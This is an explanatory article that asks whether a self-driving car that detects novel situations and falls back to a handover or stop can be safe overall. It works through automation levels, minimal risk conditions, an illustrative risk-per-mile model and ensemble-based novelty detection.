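# Can a self-driving car that fails safely in novel situations be judged safe overall?

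## What does it mean for a self-driving car to fail safely?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving, using cameras, other sensors and maps. Developers cannot test the software in every situation that may arise on the road, so they also design a fallback for when the system cannot continue, in which the car either hands control to a person or brings itself to a stop. A car fails safely if the fallback keeps the risk to people acceptably low. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations treat systems that need a person as their fallback separately from systems that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the technology vendor AUTOCRYPT.

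### A flooded lane and three cars

Suppose heavy rain has flooded the right-hand lane of a city road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. A road worker stands beside the water and waves traffic around it, across the solid centre line. Most drivers would slow down, read the gesture and follow it. This is harder for software, because a camera shows the surface of the water but not its depth, and the worker's signal conflicts with the lane markings. At 40 miles per hour a car covers about 18 metres a second, so a driver or computer that recognises the flood from 100 metres away has five to six seconds before the car reaches it, unless the car brakes.

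Who has to do what in those seconds depends on the car's driving automation level. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In an earlier edition, SAE International (2018) explained that a level describes the role the design gives to the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, not necessarily how well each performs it. A level 4 car could therefore drive worse than a level 2 car with an attentive driver. At level 0 the person does all the driving, at level 1 the person shares it with a single function such as cruise control, and a level 5 system would drive wherever a person could. The flooded lane example best shows how levels 2, 3 and 4 differ.

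In the level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Under a regulation from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), such assistance systems "do not completely take over the driving task", so the driver remains responsible. The driver has to notice the water and the worker, and also that the car is not reacting to them. The car may not warn the driver. Stepping in without a warning is called an unrequested takeover, and the driver has only the time left after noticing the problem, which is less than three seconds for a driver who looks up 50 metres from the water.

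A level 3 car does all of the driving, but only inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its engineers designed it for. The driver may attend to other things but must stay ready to take over. The system has to notice a problem and issue a takeover request, which signals that the driver must be back in control within a set number of seconds, called the time budget. (SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene"; UN rules call it a "transition demand".) SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, requires the driver to respond "in a timely manner" but gives no figure. It also requires the driver to respond to certain failures elsewhere in the vehicle.

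A car needs distance to give its driver time to respond to a request to take over. To give the driver ten seconds at 40 miles per hour, it must send the request about 180 metres before a flooded stretch of road. If its sensors can identify the flood only from 100 metres, it must also brake to give the driver that much time.

Some drivers will not respond when the system asks them to take over. UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on what Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency calls motorway-type roads in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Under the text that MarkLines reproduces, the displays that the driver was using for other activities must switch off as soon as the request begins, and the system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond appropriately. Even so, a level 3 system may be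 able to drive in some situations where it cannot manage the fallback, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), and in those situations it needs the person.

The level 4 car may have nobody at the wheel, so the system has to notice the flood, decide what to do and do it before the car reaches the water. If the car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. The resulting stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. Once the car has stopped, a remote operator may have minutes to look through its cameras and advise it, but the radio link can degrade. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) therefore propose letting a car rely on remote help only where it could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

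On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The software recognised the hazard but did not treat it as a reason to stop. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the floodwater of Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Another Waymo recall involved roadworks and followed incidents in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

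### What must keep working after a fault

Engineers readily use the term "fail-safe" for machines that are harmless when they stand still. A train can often stop safely because signals hold the next train back from the occupied stretch of track. A car that stops in a motorway lane depends on the drivers behind it to see it and brake. Some of the car's functions must therefore survive the fault, so that it can keep steering, braking and sensing its surroundings until it reaches a safer place.

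Until recently, many papers on automated vehicles used terms for safe failure loosely, without defining them. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the competing usages and proposed one scheme. The scheme is based on the idea of a safe state, defined as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". For any combination of faults *f*, the value *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system remains in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is safe but no longer provides that function, and −1 otherwise. The last criterion compares the performance still available with the nominal performance, which is the performance expected of a system without faults.

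| Regime | Does the function continue? | Performance | Safe state? | *o*(*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | At least nominal | Yes | 1 |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Below nominal | Yes | 1 |
| Fail-safe | No | None | Yes | 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes or no | Any | No | −1 |

An engine's limp-home mode, which allows the trip to continue at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. Stolte and colleagues also consider a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the steering wheel. When one motor develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack so that it exerts no force. That motor is fail-safe because it stops working in a harmless way. Whether the steering as a whole is still safe depends on the other motor. If that motor alone can supply all the torque that the steering requires, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to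 drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that, the steering is unsafe, even though the faulty motor is fail-safe.

The same label can therefore be true of a component but not of the whole car, and it holds only for particular faults. One combination of faults that the engineers did not cover invalidates it for the whole system. Engineers would have to know every combination to apply the label that broadly, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

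For a level 4 car to be fail-safe as a whole, it needs parts that are better than fail-safe. The German research project UNICAR*agil* built its emergency stop on this principle. The software for normal driving produces both a path for the trip and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each section. A separate subsystem, Safe Halt, receives the emergency path, so it already has a path to a standstill if the main software fails.

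### Why a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

Under the published definitions, a car that stops at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre is not necessarily in a safe state. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records two versions of the British standards body's definition. In January 2020 it was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the stop had only to "reduce the risk of a crash". A risk can fall a long way and still be too high. Stolte and colleagues likewise conclude that the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed what society accepts, in which case the condition is not a safe state.

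In the flooded street, the level 4 car might stop in its lane just short of the water, with its hazard lights on. That may be the least dangerous thing it can do, though it may still be quite dangerous if the rain is heavy and the traffic behind is fast. A car that instead brakes in a straight line without regard to its surroundings may end up somewhere harmless, but Brettin and colleagues would not call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the car does not compare the risks of different stopping places.

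A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares three cars that have stopped in a lane of moving traffic. One has a broken driveshaft and cannot reach the shoulder. Another is on a narrow road that a blizzard has blocked for everyone. The third has hit a deer and lost the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Each car has done the best it could, but a working driving system would have reached the shoulder only in the third case. The post therefore distinguishes the *attainable* minimal risk condition, which the car can reach with the system it has left, from the *expected* one, which a working system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. When the two differ, the driving system has failed, even if the failure is excusable.

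The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on how a minimal risk condition is defined. A level 4 system reaches that condition without human help. If any stop the system can manage counted, every system that can halt in its lane would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist. A developer could then give a car a higher level by requiring less of it. The post's remedy is a minimum requirement that the car stop outside the lanes of moving traffic unless the road, or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevents it.

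The new UN rules use a more cautious name, "mitigated risk condition". The guidance does not prescribe a single end state, and the examples in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, SAE commented on the draft reporting duties in a proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report a car that fails to reach the condition when it should, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place.

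### Broken parts, known limits and the unforeseen

"Failure" has so far covered different kinds of events. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are faults, such as a dead sensor, a software error or a loss of power. Some are limits of the operational design domain, as when the car reaches the end of the roads it may use and no driver takes over. Others are things the design did not consider, including known hazards that turn out more severe than the engineers assumed, and combinations of events that nobody imagined or that everybody dismissed as too unlikely.

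Engineers have the best tools for dealing with broken parts. They can list the parts, work out how each may break and install a monitor for it, such as a check that a camera still delivers images. They also define the limits of the design domain beforehand, so the car can compare its position with a map or the rainfall with a threshold. But they cannot prepare a specific check for a situation that nobody foresaw. Every part may be working and the car may be on a permitted road in permitted weather, so the monitors for faults and limits may not react. The scheme of Stolte and colleagues does not cover such situations, because their definitions explicitly presume that the engineers have specified the system sufficiently and considered all its technological limitations.

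The flooded lane shows how easily a situation can move between these kinds. Kröger and Brettin list flooding and roadworks with special signalling among the changes that a car may meet inside its design domain. Each is foreseeable, but perhaps no one designed or tested for floodwater together with a worker waving cars across a solid line. After the incident in San Antonio, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk is elevated. This placed a situation that the cars had handled badly outside their design domain.

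Here, a novel situation is one unlike those the developers designed, trained or tested the system for, whether or not it lies inside the operational design domain. Can a self-driving car that cannot handle every novel situation still be safe overall if it detects the ones it cannot handle and then hands over control or stops? Or do the handovers, the stops and the situations it fails to detect create enough danger to make it unsafe overall?

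## Does failing safely separate safety from usefulness?

The argument that a self-driving car can be safe without mastering every situation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The car detects the novel situations that it cannot handle.
2. Each detection triggers a fallback, and the fallback does little harm.
3. Unfamiliar situations therefore cost trips, not lives.

If both premises hold, a developer can treat safety and usefulness as separate problems. Suppose engineers teach the car to follow a road worker's gestures. The car then completes more trips but becomes no safer, because before the change it would have stopped in front of the worker, delaying its passengers but hurting nobody. A company could therefore put such a car on the road while its software still had a lot to learn.

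For premise 1, "detects" must mean that the software both senses a hazard and recognizes, early enough to act, that it cannot handle the situation. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but drove on. Without timely recognition, the result is a silent failure, an error that triggers no fallback because the system does not notice it.

### Slowing down for the unfamiliar

Careful people drive roughly as the argument describes. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance (2022) estimated that human drivers are far more reliable than machine-learning models. Ivan Vendrov commented that the comparison was unfair because classifying things correctly is a different skill from avoiding catastrophe. He thought people are probably worse than deep-learning systems at making sense of a scene in less than a second, but avoid catastrophe by acting conservatively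 when something is new to them. For example, a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down just in case.

Vendrov then applied the idea to software. The best models correctly read about 99.9% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He imagined that existing networks could make only one mistake in a million, or in ten million, if they answered "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. This is the safe-failure argument on a small scale, because the network declines to read about 20 of the 10,000 test images so that it almost never gives a wrong answer.

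Ash Gray, another commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked how anyone would do this, because getting a neural network to output a meaningful "I don't know" was still cutting-edge research. Vendrov pointed to calibration methods, which adjust a network's confidence scores until they match how often it is right. The network could then abstain whenever its confidence was below 90% for every digit. Gray accepted this for MNIST but doubted it would work on more complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. Even for MNIST, Vendrov's figure was a guess that the test set could not confirm. A perfect score on the remaining 9,980 images would show, with 95% confidence, only that the network errs on fewer than about one in 3,300 images.

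A car also can't simply decline to answer, as the digit reader can without putting anyone at risk. If it can't interpret a street, it is still moving at 40 miles per hour and has to stop somewhere. Vendrov's driver loses little by slowing down, because the driver gains time to work out what the object is and can speed up again if it turns out to be a plastic bag. Software can slow the car too, and if it does so early it may not need a fallback. But the extra time helps only if the software can use it to interpret the scene better, and it may interpret the road worker no better at 10 miles per hour than at 40.

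### Does braking count as handling the situation?

Two years before Vance's post, commenters in another LessWrong thread, *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), argued over the opposite claim. The thread discussed an essay in which Etzioni, a known sceptic about AI risk, listed fully self-driving cars among the warning signs that human-level AI was close. One commenter thought that a car's failure to recognise an object in the snow had little to do with the problems AI safety researchers usually discuss. Another participant replied that recognition is not the main difficulty, because the world will always contain objects that fit none of the software's categories. The car has to decide what to do about them, and "a self-driving car which cannot correctly handle unrecognized objects is not safe".

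This contradicts the safe-failure argument only if "correctly handle" means driving past an unknown object as a competent person would. If stopping for the object also counts, the two positions agree. An earlier remark in the exchange suggests that stopping would at least be possible, since its only objection to a car that braked for everything novel is to the car's usefulness, because it would give "a slow and frustrating ride".

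The commenters also disagreed about a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. One blamed the software for not recognising the object in front of it. The other replied that the system had detected something unusual and then "just froze up and waited for a second". On that description, the car met part of premise 1 but failed premise 2, because it responded to the unfamiliar object by doing nothing.

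A car needs some understanding of a scene even to stop safely in it. One commenter argued that, to brake for an object, the software need only register that something with mass is moving into the lane, which should not require advanced safety concepts. The reply was that this may be too late, because the software has to predict which objects will enter the lane. It also has to keep tracking them when it reclassifies them, or when a reflection or a picture looks like a real object. The two premises are therefore less independent than they look, because the situations that confuse the detector may also confuse the software that plans the stop.

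Another participant questioned the standard, arguing that people are not safe either, since they react slowly, drink and stop paying attention, and asking "why give preference to human failure modes?" The commenter who had called such cars unsafe then made a narrower claim, that self-driving cars would not match the safety of sober humans without handling unrecognised objects and other unusual situations, because "weird stuff occurs often enough in the real world". This claim is much easier to test because it depends on how often unusual situations occur and how much harm follows from each, though nobody in the thread estimated either. When asked for evidence, the commenter pointed out that Tesla's safety figures came mainly from highways, and inferred from the absence of better figures that the company had no better ones. This is weak support, because a company may have other reasons for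 not publishing data.

### The parked car

A car that fails safely can be safe overall and still be a car hardly anyone would want. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) argued that current AI is far from human-level general intelligence, partly because it copes badly with novel problems. One commenter objected that self-driving systems, which supposedly cannot deal with novelty, were already far safer than human drivers. Someone replied that safety is only one part of driving competence: "A parked car is 100% safe." They added that a car slowly circling a closed track would be nearly as safe, and that companies make their cars' driving somewhat more like this when they restrict the cars to chosen areas and keep people available to help.

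Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 can agree with all of this. The objection is that a low crash rate doesn't prove competence, and the safe-failure argument doesn't include the claim that it does. The objection is a good reason to report how much driving a car does as well as how safely it drives.

The parked car, though, is a misleading picture of a cautious self-driving car. Its crash rate per mile is undefined because it drives no miles, and it is safe because it is in a parking space, out of the way of traffic. A self-driving car that stops whenever it can't interpret a situation will stop in the street, with other vehicles around it, and will do so more often if its engineers make it more cautious.

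The roboticist Rodney Brooks described a stop of this kind in 2023. He was riding at night in a robotaxi run by Cruise, a service that has since closed, when the car braked hard in the middle of an intersection with nothing in front of it. It almost stopped in the path of another car coming quickly down a steep hill. The other car slowed. Brooks couldn't know why the software braked, and one ride can't show how common such events are. But a false alarm can evidently endanger people as well as delay them.

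### A model of the risk per mile

A small model makes it possible to compare these dangers. Let *R* be the expected number of injury crashes per mile. It has three parts:

*R* = *b* + λ(1 − *d*)*u* + (λ*d* + *a*)*f*

The table explains the symbols and gives a value for each. All the values are invented, and they serve only to show how the parts interact. (Here *f* is a probability, not the combination of faults for which Stolte and colleagues use the letter.)

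| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Injury crashes per mile in ordinary driving | 0.5 per million miles |
| λ | Novel situations per mile | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| *d* | Share of novel situations that the car detects | 0.99 |
| *a* | False alarms per mile | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| *u* | Chance of an injury crash when the car misses a novel situation | 1 in 100 |
| *f* | Chance of an injury crash per fallback | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 |

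The first part, *b*, is the risk when nothing unusual happens. The middle part is the risk from silent failures. The car meets λ novel situations per mile and misses a share 1 − *d* of them, and each missed situation leads to an injury crash with probability *u*. This probability is well below 1 because the car will often get through by luck. The last part is the risk from fallbacks. Real detections trigger λ*d* fallbacks per mile, false alarms trigger another *a*, and each fallback carries the risk *f*.

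The car drives 1/(λ*d* + *a*) miles between fallbacks on average. Frequent fallbacks make the service annoying and less useful, and the same fallback rate, λ*d* + *a*, multiplies *f* in the formula.

The safe-failure argument implies that *R* should not depend on λ. However strange the roads are, the car should be no more dangerous, only less useful. Collecting the terms that contain λ shows when this is true:

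*R* = *b* + *af* + λ[(1 − *d*)*u* + *df*]

The bracket must equal zero, and since none of its terms can be negative, each must be zero. If missed situations carry any risk, (1 − *d*)*u* is zero only if *d* = 1, meaning that the car detects every novel situation. The bracket then reduces to *f*, which must also be zero, meaning that no fallback ever injures anyone. Unless both conditions hold, strange roads make the car more dangerous; when they do hold, *R* equals *b* and safety is completely separate from usefulness.

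No real car will meet both conditions exactly, but this does not refute the argument. Premise 2 allows the fallback to do a little harm, and a car that misses one situation in a billion may be safe by any sensible standard. The size of the bracket is what matters.

In the formula, moving one situation from the missed group to the detected group replaces the risk *u* with the risk *f*, so a better detector makes the car safer only if *f* is smaller than *u*. It may not be smaller when a plastic bag blows across a motorway, because a car that notices nothing odd about the bag and drives over it is probably safer than one that stops for it in the fast lane.

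### A worked example

With the invented values, silent failures cause 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. The car starts a fallback about every 500 miles, so a fallback interrupts about one ten-mile trip in fifty. If one fallback in 1,000 leads to an injury crash, fallbacks add about 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, and *R* is about 2.6 per million. If only one in 10,000 does, they add 0.2 and *R* is about 0.8.

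A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison with an automated system. Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison, puts the benchmark for Phoenix at 1.98 crashes with injuries per million miles. The imaginary car's rate would be about 30% higher than this with the more dangerous fallback and about 60% lower with the safer one, even though it drives equally well between fallbacks and detects novelty equally well in both cases. It would match the benchmark at an *f* of about 1 in 1,440.

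When *f* is 1 in 1,000, false alarms account for about 1.0 injury crash per million miles, ten times as many as the situations that the car fails to notice. A company that investigated only these silent failures would miss the larger of the two sources of crashes.

A fallback this dangerous can still be worth having. If the same car never detected novel situations and never raised false alarms, it would have 10.5 injury crashes per million miles, almost all of them in novel situations. The more dangerous fallback removes about three quarters of that risk, but that is not enough to bring the car down to the benchmark.

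The next table shows how *R* changes when the car detects a larger or smaller share of novel situations and everything else stays the same.

| Share detected | Injury crashes per million miles, *f* = 1 in 1,000 | Injury crashes per million miles, *f* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Neither detection nor the fallback can fully make up for weakness in the other. With the more dangerous fallback, the car stays above the benchmark of 1.98 even if it detects every novel situation. It can miss about 13% of novel situations before reaching the benchmark if it has the safer fallback. At 50% detection, making the fallback ten times safer reduces the total by less than a fifth.

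Engineers can rarely improve detection without side effects. A detector typically produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel situations but also causes more false alarms. If lowering it raises *d* from 0.99 to 0.999, it prevents 0.09 injury crashes per million miles in situations that the car used to miss. With the safer fallback, about one extra false alarm every 1,100 miles would cancel that gain. With the more dangerous fallback, one every 12,000 miles would cancel it.

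### Why novelty does not run out

Engineers can reduce λ by training the car for more situations, so that fewer count as novel. The values of *d* and *f* then matter less. But Koopman (2026), who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that this will not go far enough to avoid the problem in the foreseeable future. Unusual situations have a "heavy tail", which means that each is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk remains important.

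He compares this to learning about a lottery from the results of a million tickets. The sample is large but probably doesn't include the grand prize, which is the most important result. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, so a developer can collect a huge amount of driving data that contains few of the situations that lead to them.

Some of these situations contain only familiar objects. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The training data may contain many people, poles and stop signs but not this combination. The LessWrong commenters were arguing about unrecognised objects, but here the software could recognise every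 object and still do the wrong thing.

The value of λ also depends on where the car drives. If the imaginary car moved to a city with ten times as many novel situations, it would drive about 90 miles between fallbacks. Its injury-crash rate would rise from 0.8 to 2.6 per million miles with the safer fallback, and from 2.6 to about 12.4 with the more dangerous one. A company can prevent this by keeping the car out of such places, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars' use of faster roads when flood risk was elevated. The company then gives up trips, and the number of miles between fallbacks does not measure that loss of usefulness.

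### How dangerous may a short fallback be?

A fallback is usually short, which gives the safe-failure side a good reply to worries about *f*. In *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, Brad Templeton (2017) assumes that a self-driving system is too complex ever to be perfect. He argues that engineers should expect every part to fail and test how the rest of the system handles the failure. Often, the car should get off the road and call another to take the passengers onwards.

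Templeton then asks how badly the car may drive on the way to the roadside. He imagines a car that normally has one incident every million miles and, in a degraded state, one every 10,000 miles. It has become 100 times less safe, and nobody should drive home in it. But if it travels only a quarter of a mile in that state, the risk is

0.25 × 1/10,000 = 1/40,000,

which is the same as the risk of 25 miles of normal driving. People accept that much risk every day. His example is a car that loses its lidar, the sensor that measures distances with laser light. Cameras and radar alone might not be good enough for a whole trip, but they could be good enough to reach the next exit.

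Using Templeton's figure in the worked example reduces the contribution of fallbacks to 0.05 per million miles and *R* to about 0.65. If anything, this overstates the danger, because it treats every incident as an injury crash. A quarter-mile fallback would reach the break-even risk of 1 in 1,440 only if the car had an injury crash about every 360 miles in its degraded state, which is more than 5,000 times its ordinary rate.

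Templeton's case is easier than a novel situation, however, because it concerns a broken part. A car without lidar may still be on an ordinary road in ordinary traffic, and engineers can switch the sensor off on a test track and measure how well the car drives. In a novel situation, the quarter of a mile that the car has to cover may be the part of the road that it misinterprets. If it were 10,000 times less safe there, instead of 100 times, a quarter of a mile would carry a risk of 1 in 400, well past the break-even point. Templeton excludes cars whose condition is "dangerous" and not merely "less safe", and says that driving in a dangerous condition must never be allowed. But a car that misinterprets its surroundings may not be able to determine which description applies.

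His calculation also ends when the car leaves the road, but *f* has to include whatever happens afterwards, such as another vehicle hitting the stopped car. It also has to include stops that never reach the roadside and, for a level 3 car, drivers who take over too late or steer badly. At level 2, where the system may give no warning, much of the danger is in *u* instead, which depends on whether the supervising driver notices the mistake in time.

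Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, and Koopman lists several things that must go right for this to work. The car has to know when to ask for help. The assistant has to understand the scene, possibly including what happened before the call, and have enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds or longer, while traffic keeps moving. The assistant may also make a mistake that the car cannot catch, such as telling it that a red light is green.

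Relying on remote help can make λ and *f* rise together, though the model treats them as unrelated. Koopman warns that an event such as a power cut could confuse many robotaxis at once and leave too few remote assistants to respond. Novel situations would then become more frequent just as each fallback became more dangerous, so the real risk would be higher than the risk calculated from average values of λ and *f*.

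Settling the argument therefore requires real values for *d*, *a* and *f*. The last two are easier to measure because every fallback leaves a record. Reviewers can judge from the recording whether the alarm was false, and they can count the injuries. At the rates in the example, about 4,300 fallbacks without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that *f* is below the break-even point, and a fleet would produce that many in roughly 2.2 million miles. *d* is much harder to measure on the road, because when a car misses a novel situation and gets through it by luck, the system records nothing unusual. Researchers therefore need tests in which they know beforehand which situations are novel.

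## Can the car tell that a situation is novel?

No sensor measures novelty directly, so engineers give the car several checks that each compare the present scene with something fixed beforehand, such as a map, a list of permitted conditions or the examples in the training data. Checks on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is permitted to drive, are the easiest to build. These checks are unusually well documented for the test cars that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018, because the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

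### Checks on the map, the weather and the sensors

Uber's operators could switch the driving system on only along routes the company had mapped in advance. The software continually compared sensor measurements with the map to verify the car's position. Before the car left the mapped area, an alert told the operator to take over. If the operator did nothing, the system sounded another alert and began to slow the car. If a sensor error or software fault occurred, the system immediately disengaged and alerted the operator at the same moment. Uber also prohibited using the system in heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operators to follow that rule.

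When the car approached the pedestrian, there was nothing for these checks to detect. The car was on its designated route, within its speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting, and the system reported no faults. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Inside the permitted area, the car relies on learned models to detect anything strange. A classifier turns camera images or lidar measurements into a score for each category of object, and a simple novelty check raises an alarm when even the highest score is low. This catches a shape that looks half like a pedestrian and half like a cyclist. It can fail completely for an object unlike anything in the training data, because training corrects the model only where there are examples. Everywhere else, the model extends the pattern it has learned, even if that pattern no longer holds,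 so it can give an unfamiliar object a high score.

A toy classifier shows the effect. Suppose it has to distinguish vehicles from pedestrians by their width *w* in metres, and that it has learned from people about 0.5 metres wide and cars about 1.8 metres wide. A standard formula for the probability that an object is a vehicle would be

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−7.07(*w* − 1.15))).

This formula gives 50% at the midpoint between the two groups and 99% for an ordinary car. For a tree trunk that lies six metres across the road, it gives a chance of less than one in 100 trillion that the object is *not* a vehicle. The classifier's confidence is much higher for the trunk than for an ordinary car, even though the trunk is much stranger than any car in the training data. Real networks use far more than one measurement, but they can extrapolate in the same way. The calibration that Vendrov proposed for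 digit readers does not solve this problem by itself, since engineers usually calibrate on familiar examples too.

### Disagreement among several models

One way to expose the problem is to train several models for the same job. Where there is plenty of data, the data force them towards similar answers. Where there is none, their answers tend to drift apart, so disagreement can serve as a sign of novelty. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built this idea into a method called robust imitative planning, which both detects unfamiliar scenes and chooses a cautious path through them. It works as follows:

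1. Researchers collect recordings of expert driving. Each pairs what the sensors observed, *x*, with the path that the expert then drove, *y*.
2. They train *K* models, each with different random starting values and a different random sample of the recordings. Model *k* learns a probability density *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*), which is high for paths that an expert would be likely to drive in that scene.
3. On the road, every model scores a candidate path by log *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*).
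4. The planner combines the scores, either by averaging them or by keeping only the lowest, and adds a term for how close the path ends to the destination. It then adjusts the path step by step to raise the total.
5. For the chosen path, the software computes the variance of the models' scores, *u*(*y*) = Varₖ[log *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]. If this exceeds a threshold, the car asks a person for help or switches to a safe default.

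The table applies the method to the flooded lane, using invented scores and omitting the destination term. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on through the water | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Swerve across the solid line at speed | −10 | −1 | −7 | −10 | 14.0 |
| Brake and stop short | −3 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0.7 |

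A car that had only model 1 would drive into the flood, and one that had only model 2 would swerve. The worst-case version of the planner brakes, because braking's lowest score, −4, is higher than the lowest score of either other plan. The two models' scores for braking are also fairly close, so with a threshold of 5 the car would brake without raising an alarm. Either of the other plans would have triggered an alarm.

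Filos and colleagues trained the method in one simulated town, then tested it on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns, which the town lacked. On the hills, the averaging version completed 97.5% of its runs without an infraction, compared with 70% for the single-model planner on which the method builds. In the roundabouts, the worst-case version completed 42% without an infraction, the single-model planner 20%, and another earlier method 8%. Both the single-model planner and the other earlier method had scored almost 100% on a standard test without such unfamiliar features, so their high scores on familiar kinds of road did not predict how they would perform on unfamiliar ones.

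A planner that fails in 58% of roundabouts needs a fallback, so how well it warns of failure matters as much as how well it drives. For each planner, the researchers collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at its uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The variance among the models was a useful warning sign, but the single model's own score was not. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 72 metres in four seconds, which is more than enough distance to stop on a dry road.

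*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a plain-language account by the Oxford research group OATML, explains why the single score is a poor signal of novelty. At a junction, turning left and turning right may both be reasonable until someone specifies the destination, so a model can be uncertain there even after seeing thousands of junctions. The group calls this uncertainty aleatoric, and more training will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data and shrinks as researchers fill them. A novelty detector has to pick out the epistemic part, and disagreement among models is an estimate of it.

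All the models learn from the same recordings, so if none of those recordings shows deep water, every model may treat a flood as a wet road. Their predictions would then agree, and the variance would be low despite the novelty. OATML also notes that running several models may take too long in an emergency. The simulated tests covered strange road layouts, which are only one kind of novelty. These results from 2020 show that the idea can work, but they cannot provide the value of *d*, the share of novel situations detected, for a car on today's roads.

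Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the main software while the car is driving. It might test whether the planned path runs through something solid, whether the camera and the lidar agree about an object, or whether the main software keeps reclassifying the object. A monitor can be much simpler than the driving software and need not make the same mistakes, but engineers have to think of each warning sign beforehand.

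### Why half of the alarms may be false

Each of these detectors needs a threshold. Filos and colleagues chose what share of dangerous scenes the alarm may miss, then found the threshold that gives this share on validation data. That choice determines the number of false alarms, which can be large because the car runs so many checks and novel situations are so rare.

Suppose the car makes 100 checks a mile, or one every 16 metres, and that a check raises a false alarm once in 100,000 times. This sounds like an excellent detector. But 1,000 miles of driving involve 100,000 checks, so the car has one false alarm in that distance. If it also meets one novel situation per 1,000 miles and detects 99% of them, it has 0.99 justified alarms. The needless share is

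1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50%.

The next table keeps everything else the same and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False alarms per check | False alarms per 1,000 miles | Needless share of fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9% |

When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, it said Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At the invented rates in the middle row, a fleet driving that much would make about 2,000 needless fallbacks and still miss 20 novel situations each week.

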